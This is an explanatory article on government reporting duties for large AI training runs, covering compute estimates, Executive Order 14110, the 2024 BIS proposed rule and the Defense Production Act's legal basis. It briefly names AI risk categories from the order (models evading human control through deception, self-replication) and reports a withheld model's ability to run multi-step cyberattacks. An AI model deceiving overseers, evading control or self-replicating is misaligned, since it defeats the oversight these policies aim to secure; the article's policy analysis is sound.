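# Mandatory disclosure of AI training runs to governments: legal authority and industry objections

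## What is a training run, and why would a government want it reported?

Mandatory disclosure of AI training runs is a legal duty on companies that build large AI models to tell a government what they are training, how they protect it and what their safety tests have found. The United States imposed such a duty in October 2023, through Executive Order 14110, and dropped it in January 2025. The European Union, California and New York now impose reporting duties by statute. Much of the American dispute was about whether a president could create the duty under a 1950 defence production law or whether Congress had to. The rest was about cost, secrecy and whether the reports would be useful to officials. Both arguments depend on what a company knows about its model and when it knows it.

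### From plan to release

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers by processing data, and it often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, so a thief would want them.

Work on a model starts well before the training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide development into design, training and enhancement, followed by deployment. During design, engineers choose the model's size and structure and the data. The company also has to secure a computing cluster, a group of networked chips that can work together on one run. By then it knows roughly how much computation it will use. A government could ask for notice at this point, before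 there is a trained model to steal or misuse.

The main run, called pretraining, comes next. Software feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters, or weights, to reduce the error. This step normally takes most of the computation. Partly trained weights exist from early on, so a government could already ask where the cluster is and who can access them.

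In later training, developers turn the raw model into something people can use by fine-tuning it on smaller, chosen sets of examples and rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They also test it, partly by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. Officials would most like to have the test results, but these come late because developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Staff may then use the model internally for some time before the public hears of it, if the public ever does. A government could ask for a report when internal use begins, at release, or after something has gone wrong.

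In practice these stages overlap, and a company may keep training a model after releasing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat all the provider's work on a model, from the start of the large pretraining run onward, as work on the same model. Without a rule like this, a company could avoid ever reaching a reporting threshold by calling each update a new, small model.

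### Counting operations

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers usually write FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the number format that most training uses. The size of a run is the total number of operations it takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip, which is measured in operations per second. They give the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. Regulators have used totals for model thresholds and speeds for cluster thresholds, because one cluster can run many different jobs.

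For ordinary language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training, repeats included. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the correction takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, using the total parameter count for N overestimates C.

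Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly five times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little under half the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. A developer intending to offer this model in Europe would have to notify the Commission, but the American order would not have required a notice. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

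The European Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, found by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. On 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 989 trillion operations per second each and half of top speed, the run in the example would take about 56 days. Because a company has to plan for all of these quantities in advance, the Commission expects it to make the estimate before pretraining starts. In its notice, the company gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the method. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%, which would put the example between about 3.4 and 6.2 × 10^25 operations, still between the two thresholds.

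There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to count it. The Commission wants to include the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and any privately generated training data, including data the developer generated but discarded. It excludes testing, red-teaming and failed experiments that informed the engineers but didn't contribute to the model. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, and that measuring again after each round of fine-tuning is impractical. Those shares date from 2024 and may well be higher now. They also concede that training after pretraining can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would, which makes excluding it harder to defend than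 the percentages suggest. There is a separate dispute about how well any count of operations tracks danger.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorts the demands on AI companies into four groups: notice before a large run, information about security, reports on big data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. Security information and test results can be grouped together because both describe the state of a particular model. His list omits incident reports, which need a separate category.

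A developer gives notice of a run by informing the government, sometimes very briefly, that a run above a certain size is planned or under way. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must do this within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold. The notice consists mainly of an estimate of the number of computing operations and an explanation of how the provider reached it. Officials learn the scale and rough timing of the work, but not what the model will be able to do.

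Reports on security and tests are more detailed, covering the physical and digital protection of the weights, the results of red-teaming and the company's response to them. A company can describe its security plans early but can report test results only once it has a model to test, so these reports tend to recur. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, requires developers to report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the risks of using their models internally (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

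Reports on computing clusters cover who has the chips, where they are and how fast they run together, regardless of what the owner is using them for. Their main use is to check the notices. If a company has a cluster large enough for a run above the threshold but has never filed a notice, officials can ask the company what it is running.

An incident report is a notice that a model has caused or nearly caused harm, and it is due soon after the event. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. A developer could file every incident report on time without ever disclosing the training run that produced the model.

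These reports need not be public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the AI Act, providers keep technical documentation on a model's design, training and computing resources, which the EU's AI Office can request, while the public gets a summary of the training content. Delaney and colleagues would put a company's defences against its own insiders in a confidential annex, because a published account could guide a malicious employee. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes general summaries for the public and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted auditors. But Sastry and colleagues note that a regulator holding such reports from every leading company would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and that even staff moving between the regulator and competing firms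 could leak valuable knowledge.

A duty to report also differs from a licence, because the company can go ahead without waiting for an official to agree. Belfield describes how a notice requirement could grow into a compulsory risk assessment and eventually into prior approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He considers this reasonable if risks rise. Sastry and colleagues list the worries of critics, who expect licensing to shut out competitors and let large firms capture the regulator. Anyone who shares those worries has reason to look hard at a notice rule too. Reporting can also come with other obligations. In the EU, a company whose model crosses the threshold must normally test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft.

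Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, discusses a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a newly trained model to help build a stronger one. This would restrict how the company uses the model but would not by itself require the company to tell a government that the model exists, although officials could hardly enforce the waiting period without knowing.

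### The case for advance notice

The basic argument for reporting is that without it, governments know little about training runs. Before Executive Order 14110, according to Sastry and colleagues, only the companies knew the details of their largest runs, and the US government typically learned of an advanced model after its public announcement. Belfield says the same of governments generally, except that some companies chose to warn them in advance.

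The delay matters because companies do not announce their models as soon as they have trained them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, the date of its *System Card* (2026). Even then, only a small group of cybersecurity partners received the model, because Anthropic judged its ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release.

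Delaney and colleagues, who collected these cases, thought in April 2026 that the internal period had been getting shorter. Later reporting suggests that the gap has not closed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe models that some staff think their companies should not release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, used a chart by the evaluation group METR to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. This is one blogger's reading of one company's data, but it covers seven months rather than a single launch.

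A model can do damage before it is released. Staff may give it access to training systems, security controls and the weights of other models, and some employees work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. An outsider or an employee could also steal its weights. A company may have commercial reasons to keep its best model private, since releasing a system that speeds up AI research would help competitors. A rule that requires disclosure only at release would not cover such a model.

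Notice before the run gives officials time to ask about security before there are weights to protect, line up people to test the model, and agree with the company on when results will arrive. Giving notice should take the company little extra work, because it has already planned the run and estimated its size. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year. Even if such runs are now more frequent, there would be few notices.

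If a developer reports that a run of 4.8 × 10^25 operations will start in March, officials still cannot tell from the notice whether the resulting model could help someone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter for deciding where officials should look more closely, and a notice is of very little use if nobody follows it up.

Officials in Washington also know more than they did in 2023. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, which large companies had seen and open-source developers mostly had not. Pressure for more information has continued. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies tell the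 government how they use AI to develop new models. An unpublished framework may give some officials what they need, but outsiders can't check whether a company must report before a training run or only when it has a product to show.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

American policy on disclosure started with voluntary commitments from seven companies, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released.

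The companies agreed to red-team new models with outside experts before major public releases, testing for risks including biological, chemical and cyber threats. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and publish a report on each significant new public release, including its safety evaluations and limitations.

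The commitments did not require companies to tell the government about a training run in advance. The reports were for the public and were due at release, so an unreleased model would never have needed one. The companies promised to share information with governments, but the commitments did not specify a deadline, threshold or agency. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they also did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Three months after the commitments were announced, Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of the largest runs.

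## What did the United States require developers to report from 2023 to 2025?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and support industry for national defence. A developer therefore had nothing to file until the Commerce Department sent it a demand.

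### What section 4.2 covered

The main reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even if its developer had added safeguards for users. This makes sense if theft is a concern, because someone who steals the weights can often train the safeguards away.

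Companies had to report their current and planned training activities "on an ongoing basis", along with the physical and digital protections around the training process. The concern was tampering as well as theft, because an intruder who can alter the data or code during training could change how the finished model behaves.

Developers also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and how the weights were protected. One company can own weights that another possesses, for instance when a developer stores its weights in a cloud company's data centre.

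The order also required companies to report the results of red-teaming and the steps they had taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on how to run the tests. Until NIST issued the guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already done on four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain and use, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not itself require testing, so a company that had not tested for one of these had no result to report.

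The duty to report computing clusters was wider. It applied to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, even if it didn't train models, so a cloud provider renting out its chips would have been covered. They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department, under emergency economic powers rather than the DPA, to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

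### The thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which the developer often learns only after training. The order therefore told the secretary of commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. In the interim, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

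The reporting requirement covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. The links could be indirect, so if machine A connected to B and B to C at the required speed, all three belonged to the cluster.

The cluster threshold makes more sense alongside the model threshold:

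10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No real training run keeps every chip at top speed. At 40% of top speed, the same cluster would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The order thus covered clusters that could finish a reportable run in roughly a month.

A cluster below the reporting threshold could also complete a reportable training run. Reaching the cluster threshold takes about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 20,000 chips in the previous section's example would reach only a fifth of it, but at half of top speed they could complete 10^26 operations in about 117 days. The developer would have had to report that run, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster. If the developer had failed to report the run, officials relying on cluster reports would have missed it.

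The cluster reports would have been almost no help with biological models, because a hundred H100s, too few to require a report, can perform 10^23 operations in a little over three weeks at half speed. The lower threshold is also hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a model trained mainly on DNA has hardly been trained on "broad data" and may well have fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

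The interim threshold covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this includes only finished runs, but the order was plainly meant to require reports on planned runs too. The Commerce Department later addressed this minor discrepancy by including planned runs in its proposed rule.

### The first demands, January 2024

The Commerce Department made its first demands on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the survey for the department, gave this date in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule it proposed that September.

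Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the survey publicly on the day it went out. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), she said companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. She did not say what the government might do with the information. The article mistakenly gives the reporting threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would be a million times the speed the order set for a large computing cluster.

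Three days later the administration announced that it had met the deadline. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) says that the administration used the DPA to "compel" reports from developers of the most powerful systems, especially safety test results, and that companies must also report large clusters. The aim, as Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan described it, was "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials could have had no sound way to compare two companies' results on the same danger.

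The announcement did not specify the legal form of the demand. Even in September, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote only that the announcement "now appears" to have meant the survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called this a "pilot survey", although answering was compulsory.

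The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that developers had notified the department of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large clusters capable of such training. It does not name the companies, give the number of reports, or describe any government response to them.

It is also unclear which models the test results covered. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the order's lowest computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". If so, the companies were probably reporting on unfinished or unreleased models, or on models below the threshold. Any of these is possible, because the survey went to companies planning to build models above the threshold as well as those already building them.

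In *AI disclosures*, Holmes (2024) filed a freedom of information request with NIST for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other companies had submitted under section 4.2. NIST replied, but the public file on the request contains none of the companies' reports. He had little chance of getting them because BIS had run the survey, and BIS treats survey answers as confidential business information under the DPA.

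### The 2024 proposed rule

The order called for continuing reports, but a survey is normally done only once, so BIS released a proposed rule on 9 September 2024. The Federal Register published it two days later (89 FR 73612), with comments due by 11 October. The rule would have added a section to the regulations on industrial base surveys, the compulsory questionnaires that BIS uses to study whether American industry can meet defence needs.

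BIS justified the rule mainly by the needs of defence manufacturers. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. BIS said the government had to know how many companies were building such models, in case it needed to stimulate their development, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products. BIS also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. Buchanan's aim, by contrast, was to check that systems were safe before the public got them, and this difference matters for whether the DPA allowed the government to require the reports.

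The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they were, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and non-profit research centres could be covered. A subsidiary incorporated abroad apparently would not be, and neither would a foreign developer with no American presence.

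A covered person had to notify BIS by email if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The computation alone triggered the notice, so a company did not have to decide whether its model was dangerous. Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The 15 April notice, for example, had to list any training runs or acquisitions planned up to 15 October.

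This schedule would have given officials months of warning of runs planned well ahead, but it worked less well for late decisions. If a company with a cluster exactly at the threshold had decided on 20 April to start a run of just over 10^26 operations on 1 May, the run would have finished around 30 May at 40% use, more than six weeks before the next notice was due. Companies usually plan frontier runs further ahead than that, but a rule requiring notice a fixed number of days before a run would have covered late decisions too.

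After receiving a company's quarterly email, BIS would reply with questions about training and its security, the weights and their protection, and red-team results. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and BIS could repeat the request until it was satisfied. The company would have seven days to answer questions clarifying an earlier answer, though it could ask for more time.

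In the late-decision example, officials might not have learned how the company was protecting the model's weights until mid-August or later, about eleven weeks after the run ended. The weights could have been stolen during that time.

Once a company had reported, it could stop reporting only after confirming for seven consecutive quarters that it had no reportable activity. Companies that had fully answered the January survey had to report only changes.

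When it published the rule, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all "well-resourced technology companies". It put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. A BIS survey usually takes a company about 11 hours, according to *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the bureau's later filing on its survey programme. A year of AI reports would therefore have taken each company about 30 times as long as an ordinary survey. At the $57.78 an hour that BIS uses to price survey work, the total would have been about $289,000 a year, although the security engineers and lawyers who would have written the answers cost a good deal more per hour. Developers and trade groups also objected to the burden and the schedule.

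The new section contained no penalty of its own, so a company that refused to answer would have faced the existing Defense Production Act penalties for ignoring a survey from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Federal paperwork law also bars the government from punishing anyone for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to meet that condition by using the existing approval for its industrial surveys. Under its general survey rules, BIS could grant extensions to a company that was running late, usually of up to two weeks at a time.

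### Where the rule departed from the order

BIS kept the two main numbers, 10^26 for models and 10^20 for clusters, but changed several of the conditions around them.

| | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts towards 10^26 | All computation used to train the model | Computation in a "training run" |
| Mainly biological models | Over 10^23 operations | Separate survey planned |
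| Cluster network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Cluster top speed | Basis not specified | Measured "without sparsity" |
| Red-team results | Tests based on NIST guidance, once available | "Relevant" tests |
| Further information | None listed | Other matters of safety, reliability or national security |

Tripling the required network speed would have excluded clusters with slower connections, while dropping the single-site condition would have brought in machines spread over several buildings, which matters if developers start to split one run between sites. The phrase "without sparsity" means that a chip's speed is counted without the gain from skipping zeros in a calculation. Some chips can do this, and manufacturers may quote a top speed twice as high for work that allows it. With the doubled figure for the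 H100, about 51,000 chips would have reached the threshold instead of 101,000.

The change from counting a model's total computation to counting a "training run" could have mattered more. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for later training, the model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26, above the order's threshold. Under the rule, whether the developer had to report would have depended on whether the two stages counted as one run or two. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning but did not explain how to add separate stages. The European Commission's later rule on updates to a model avoids this problem.

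BIS also widened the list of subjects it could ask about to include any "other information" on the safety and reliability of dual-use models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security. In its explanation of the rule, BIS listed this as something the order required. But the order's list for model developers includes only training activities, weights and red-team results, so a company could reasonably have questioned the basis for the demand.

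The order expressly required owners to report the location and computing power of their clusters, but the rule's listed questions did not include either. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive. The rule was also triggered by an event, such as acquiring or developing a cluster, while the order covered anyone who possessed one. An owner that already had a large cluster, had not received the January survey and planned no large run might have argued that it had nothing to report.

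### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also cancels dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda.

Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, though some papers credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is understandable, because the opening section of 14179, in the Federal Register (2025), states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so the revocation had already happened. Trump also named 14148 as the revoking order in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025. Congress printed the letter with 14148 as the White House's *Initial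 Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Congressional Research Service gives the same account in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Executive Order 14179 required White House officials to immediately review what agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might hinder American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and within the law, or propose to do so. If that would take time, officials were to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed.

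The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never made its proposed rule final, so the rule never had legal force. BIS does not appear to have published a notice withdrawing it, and in February 2026 a public tracker of federal rules still listed it as awaiting a possible final version. But the order that had instructed BIS to propose the rule had been revoked, so any attempt to finish it would have needed a new justification.

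The Commerce Department kept its authority to survey industry under the DPA, because neither of Trump's orders revoked Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that gives it that authority. When BIS sought to renew its general clearance for industrial surveys in 2025, it listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it had conducted, along with others on flu vaccines and older types of computer chip.

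## Does the Defense Production Act authorise compelled reports on AI training?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) probably authorises a one-off survey of AI developers. A permanent duty to report every quarter is harder to defend, and the act gives the president no clear power to make a company test a model or hand it over. No court appears to have ruled on these questions, and no developer seems to have challenged the January 2024 survey before President Trump revoked the order behind it. The answer depends mostly on section 705 of the act and on how judges read broad grants of power to presidents.

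### The act's three titles

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. The act originally had seven titles, three of which remain. The original act let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control credit. Congress let those powers lapse after the war, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee.

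Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. Title III authorises loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production of essential goods. Title VII contains the remaining provisions, including the act's definitions, its expiry date and, in section 705, the power to collect information.

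Neither Title I nor Title III of the DPA can support a reporting duty by itself. Title I covers orders for goods, not questions about training runs, and Title III provides subsidies, which don't compel anyone to do anything. Executive Order 14110 cited the DPA as a whole, but its reporting demands had to rest on section 705.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) applies to "any person", which includes companies, whether or not they sell to the military. Section 713, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, limits the act to the United States, its territories and the District of Columbia. The act therefore does not apply to a foreign developer with no American presence, and the 2024 proposed rule may have gone too far in covering American citizens wherever they were.

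Under the Defense Production Act, the president can act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the survey power on the commerce secretary's behalf.

Section 705 allows these demands for two purposes. The original wording lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. In December 2003, Congress added a sentence under which this authority includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence. Officials relying on the original wording would have to connect reports on AI training runs to something they were doing under the act, such as placing priority orders.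 If they relied on the 2003 sentence, they would arguably only need to be conducting a real industry study.

The Act also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of each inquiry before it starts, and that "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal or other responsible agency. BIS could easily have met the second condition in January 2024, because no agency had figures on training runs and a company's own publications are not agency data.

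The condition would be harder to meet now. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that companies share voluntarily. California collects reports under SB 53, and a state office could well count as an "other responsible agency". The White House also has its unpublished framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) treats it as a de facto licensing system. BIS would have to explain why all these data were inadequate, which should be easier if it requests advance notice of training runs than if it requests test results.

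Companies' answers get fairly strong protection. If the president considers them confidential, or the company asks for confidential treatment, officials cannot publish or disclose them unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. The section doesn't specify whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure, which would matter to a developer worried about how many people could read its security plans.

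Anyone who wilfully fails to answer commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general federal sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, raises the maximum fine for offences of this grade to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation. Neither sum would deter a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations. The government's better option is a court order, which it can seek under section 705 to enforce a subpoena or under section 706 to make a company comply with the act. A company that defied the order would be in contempt of court.

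### What counts as national defence

The act defines national defence broadly, covering military and energy production or construction, help for other countries' armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means physical or computer systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, including economic security and public health or safety.

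In 1950 this definition covered only military and atomic energy work, as Mehra (2025) recounts in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

People agree that the act is broad even when they disagree about whether that is good. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets presidents of both parties subsidise the industries they favour. The environmental lawyer Dan Farber writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that the act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government".

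### The case for authority

The best argument for the AI reports starts with the 2003 amendments. In a single law, Congress added critical infrastructure to the definition of national defence and industry studies to section 705. Read together, these changes let BIS study whether American industry can help protect critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Companies that train frontier models are clearly part of that industry.

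According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic held back from general release, could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take a person about 20 hours. Officials who want to know whether American industry can defend power grids and hospitals therefore have good reason to ask which companies are training such models and how well they protect the weights.

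BIS can also point to decades of industry surveys under the DPA, including on non-military subjects such as flu vaccines. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations about obstacles to additive manufacturing (3D printing). BIS sends these questionnaires to whole industries and does not first have to find an emergency or a shortage. *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion article in The Hill, described the provision behind Biden's order as "rarely used but very coercive". If that meant section 705, "coercive" is fair, but decades of surveys contradict "rarely used".

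A reporting requirement is also mild compared with the act's other powers, since the developer can keep training and release what it likes. It would be odd, though not impossible, for Congress to let a president make General Motors prioritise a ventilator contract but not let him require an AI company to report how many chips it is using.

### Mehra's objections

Mehra, then a second-year law student at Yale, argued against this use of the DPA in an article published in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order. In her reading, section 705 gives the president discretion only to enforce or administer the act, and the act is about supplies of critical goods. Earlier presidents used it to expand mining for the national defence stockpile, speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline and obtain ventilators. AI was not in short supply, since the market had brought in more than $214 billion in the year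 after Biden's order. Reports on model weights would not help produce or stockpile anything, and Mehra thought they looked more like groundwork for future regulation.

The suspicion about regulation is her strongest point. The White House adviser Ben Buchanan had presented the reports as a safety check, and BIS made its detailed argument about defence manufacturers only in September 2024, almost a year after the order. A court might conclude that officials had decided on safety oversight and then looked for a defence reason. The Commerce Department lost on this ground in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), when the Supreme Court refused to let it add a citizenship question to the census because the secretary's stated reason was a pretext.

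However, Section 4.2 of the order began by giving its aim as "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra instead quotes passages about fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content from the order's general statements of policy. A judge could learn little from them about why the order required reports on models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

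A bigger gap in Mehra's argument is that she quotes the 2003 sentence on industry studies but tests the AI reports only against the older language about enforcing or administering the act. If the 2003 sentence supplies a separate purpose, the government doesn't need to show a shortage or a planned purchase. Surveys are one way it finds out whether there is a shortage. Mehra could reply that the word "includes" makes industry studies merely one example of administering the act. Even then, Congress would have declared such studies a proper part of administering it, and most of her objection would not apply to anything that was truly a study.

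She thinks a president could probably still use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, to guard against foreign adversaries. She says the order would need a concrete connection, or "nexus", to defence capabilities, a specific threat to address, and measures tied to tangible defence needs. She bases the nexus requirement on Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order against giving federal contracts to companies that permanently replaced strikers. The case is weak support for a nexus test, because the court struck down the order for conflicting with federal labour law.

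Her test would still be sensible for a court to adopt, and the AI reports would be easier to justify under it today than in January 2025. Mythos Preview has since shown that one of the dangers she called speculative, attacks on software, is real. Questions about planned runs and the protection of weights could pass if BIS tied them to that kind of threat, but a general inquiry into whether models are ethical or unbiased would fail.

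### Surveys, quarterly reports and access to models

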